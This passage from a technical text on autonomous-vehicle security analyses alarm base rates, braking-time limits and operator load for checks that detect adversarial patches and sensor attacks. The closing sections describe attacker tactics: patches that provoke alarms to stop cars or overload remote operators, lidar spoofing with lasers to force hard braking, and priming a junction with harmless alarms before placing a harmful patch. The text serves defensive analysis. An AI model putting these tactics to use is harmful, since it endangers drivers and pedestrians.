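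The result is reassuring about posters copied from published research, but less so about creating attacks, which the researchers did not try on the cars. It also means that a consistency check needs to restore the correct detection only once during the approach to defeat a hiding attack on a car with memory, but has to block a creating attack's false sign every time it could be detected.

### How many alarms would be real?

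Let $\pi$ be the share of tracks that an attacker has manipulated, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

If a car follows 200 tracks an hour, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate produces ten false alarms an hour. If one track in a million is attacked and the check detects every attack, 5,000 hours of driving (a million tracks) produce one real alarm and about 50,000 false ones. The next table shows how the result depends on the two rates.

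| Share of tracks attacked | Real alarms, with 5% false alarms | Real alarms, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1 in 51 | 1 in 2 |
| One in a million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in a million |

The attack rates are illustrative assumptions, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of them. As long as attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false. Lowering the false-alarm rate changes this far more than raising the detection rate from 90% to 100%, which has little effect.

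Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm can lower the false-alarm rate. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.25%, or one false alarm every two hours. With a correlation of 0.5, which could arise if both checks use the same jittery bounding boxes, the joint-failure formula gives a combined rate of 2.6%, or about five false alarms an hour. Requiring agreement also means missing more attacks. If each check independently detects 90% of them, both detect only 81%.

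A company with many cars could compare alarms by location. A poster at a junction is there for every car that passes, whereas false alarms from random sensor noise are spread along the whole route. If 80 of 100 cars raise an alarm at the same wall, noise is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be harmless, such as a realistic advertisement showing a pedestrian, but a person could check the images to find out. This would protect later cars, though not the first one to pass the poster.

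### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

The vehicle can slow down, hand control to a person or stop in a safe place. If an unanswered attack would cost $H$ and a response costs $C$, responding is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})\times H>\big(1-P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})\big)\times C$$

If one alarm in 50,000 is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if an attack would do at least 50,000 times as much harm as the response. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds might meet that condition when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian. An emergency stop on a motorway would not, because it could itself cause a collision.

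The time available also limits the choice. If an obstacle is at distance $D$ and the car travels at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $a$, it has to start braking within

$$t=\frac{D}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}$$

The table gives this time for firm braking of 6 m/s².

| Distance to the obstacle | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.1 s | 1.7 s | None |
| 80 m | 8.9 s | 4.6 s | 0.6 s |
| 120 m | 13.7 s | 7.5 s | 2.0 s |

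The check, the decision and any handover must all fit into this time. A check such as PhyScout, which responded within a tenth of a second in simulation, leaves most of the time for the decision and handover. VisionGuard usually needed more than five seconds from the start of a simulated run, which could use up all the available time at 50 km/h with an obstacle 80 m away. Slowing down early gives the system more time, because braking takes about 6 m from 30 km/h, compared with 16 m from 50 km/h.

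Whether anyone can take over depends on the level of automation. Shen and colleagues explain that a driver using partial automation (level 2) has to watch the road throughout, while at level 3 the driver only has to take over on request. If taking over took five seconds, a car at 100 km/h would travel 139 m in that time. A level 4 vehicle operates without a driver within set conditions and may not have a driver's seat, so it has to respond by itself or contact a remote operator. If each vehicle raised ten false alarms an hour and each alarm took one minute to deal with, an operator could look after only six vehicles.

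### Attackers who want to cause an alarm

If every alarm stops the car, an attacker can block a road with a crude patch that causes an obvious contradiction, even if the check detects it. A more sensitive check makes this attack more reliable. PercepGuard detected nearly all patches from attackers who ignored it, so with an automatic stop, nearly all of those that changed a label would also have halted the car.

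Shen and colleagues classify attacks that leave a vehicle stuck as attacks on mobility, and those that force the system to fall back on human operators as attacks on availability. Earlier research has left vehicles stuck using a false obstacle or a traffic light that seems permanently red. A patch that triggers alarms could have either effect. At a busy junction, it could cause many cars to request help from the same few operators, leaving them less time for other vehicles.

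An attacker may also want to make the car stop suddenly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, describe attacks that use lasers to add a false vehicle to lidar data. With current equipment, it is difficult to place the false vehicle close enough to cause hard braking directly. It is easier to add a moving one at medium range, and the car may then brake hard because its software predicts a collision. A lidar added as a defence can therefore give an attacker another way to stop the car, especially if the car brakes whenever any one channel reports an obstacle.

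A milder response reduces what such an attacker can gain. If an alarm only makes the car slow down and keep a greater distance from the disputed object, provoking one causes a short delay. The system then brakes hard only if it has separate evidence, such as a solid obstacle in its path. Ignoring alarms at places that have produced many false ones would reduce the disruption further, but it would also let an attacker provoke harmless alarms at a junction for a week and then put up a harmful patch there.
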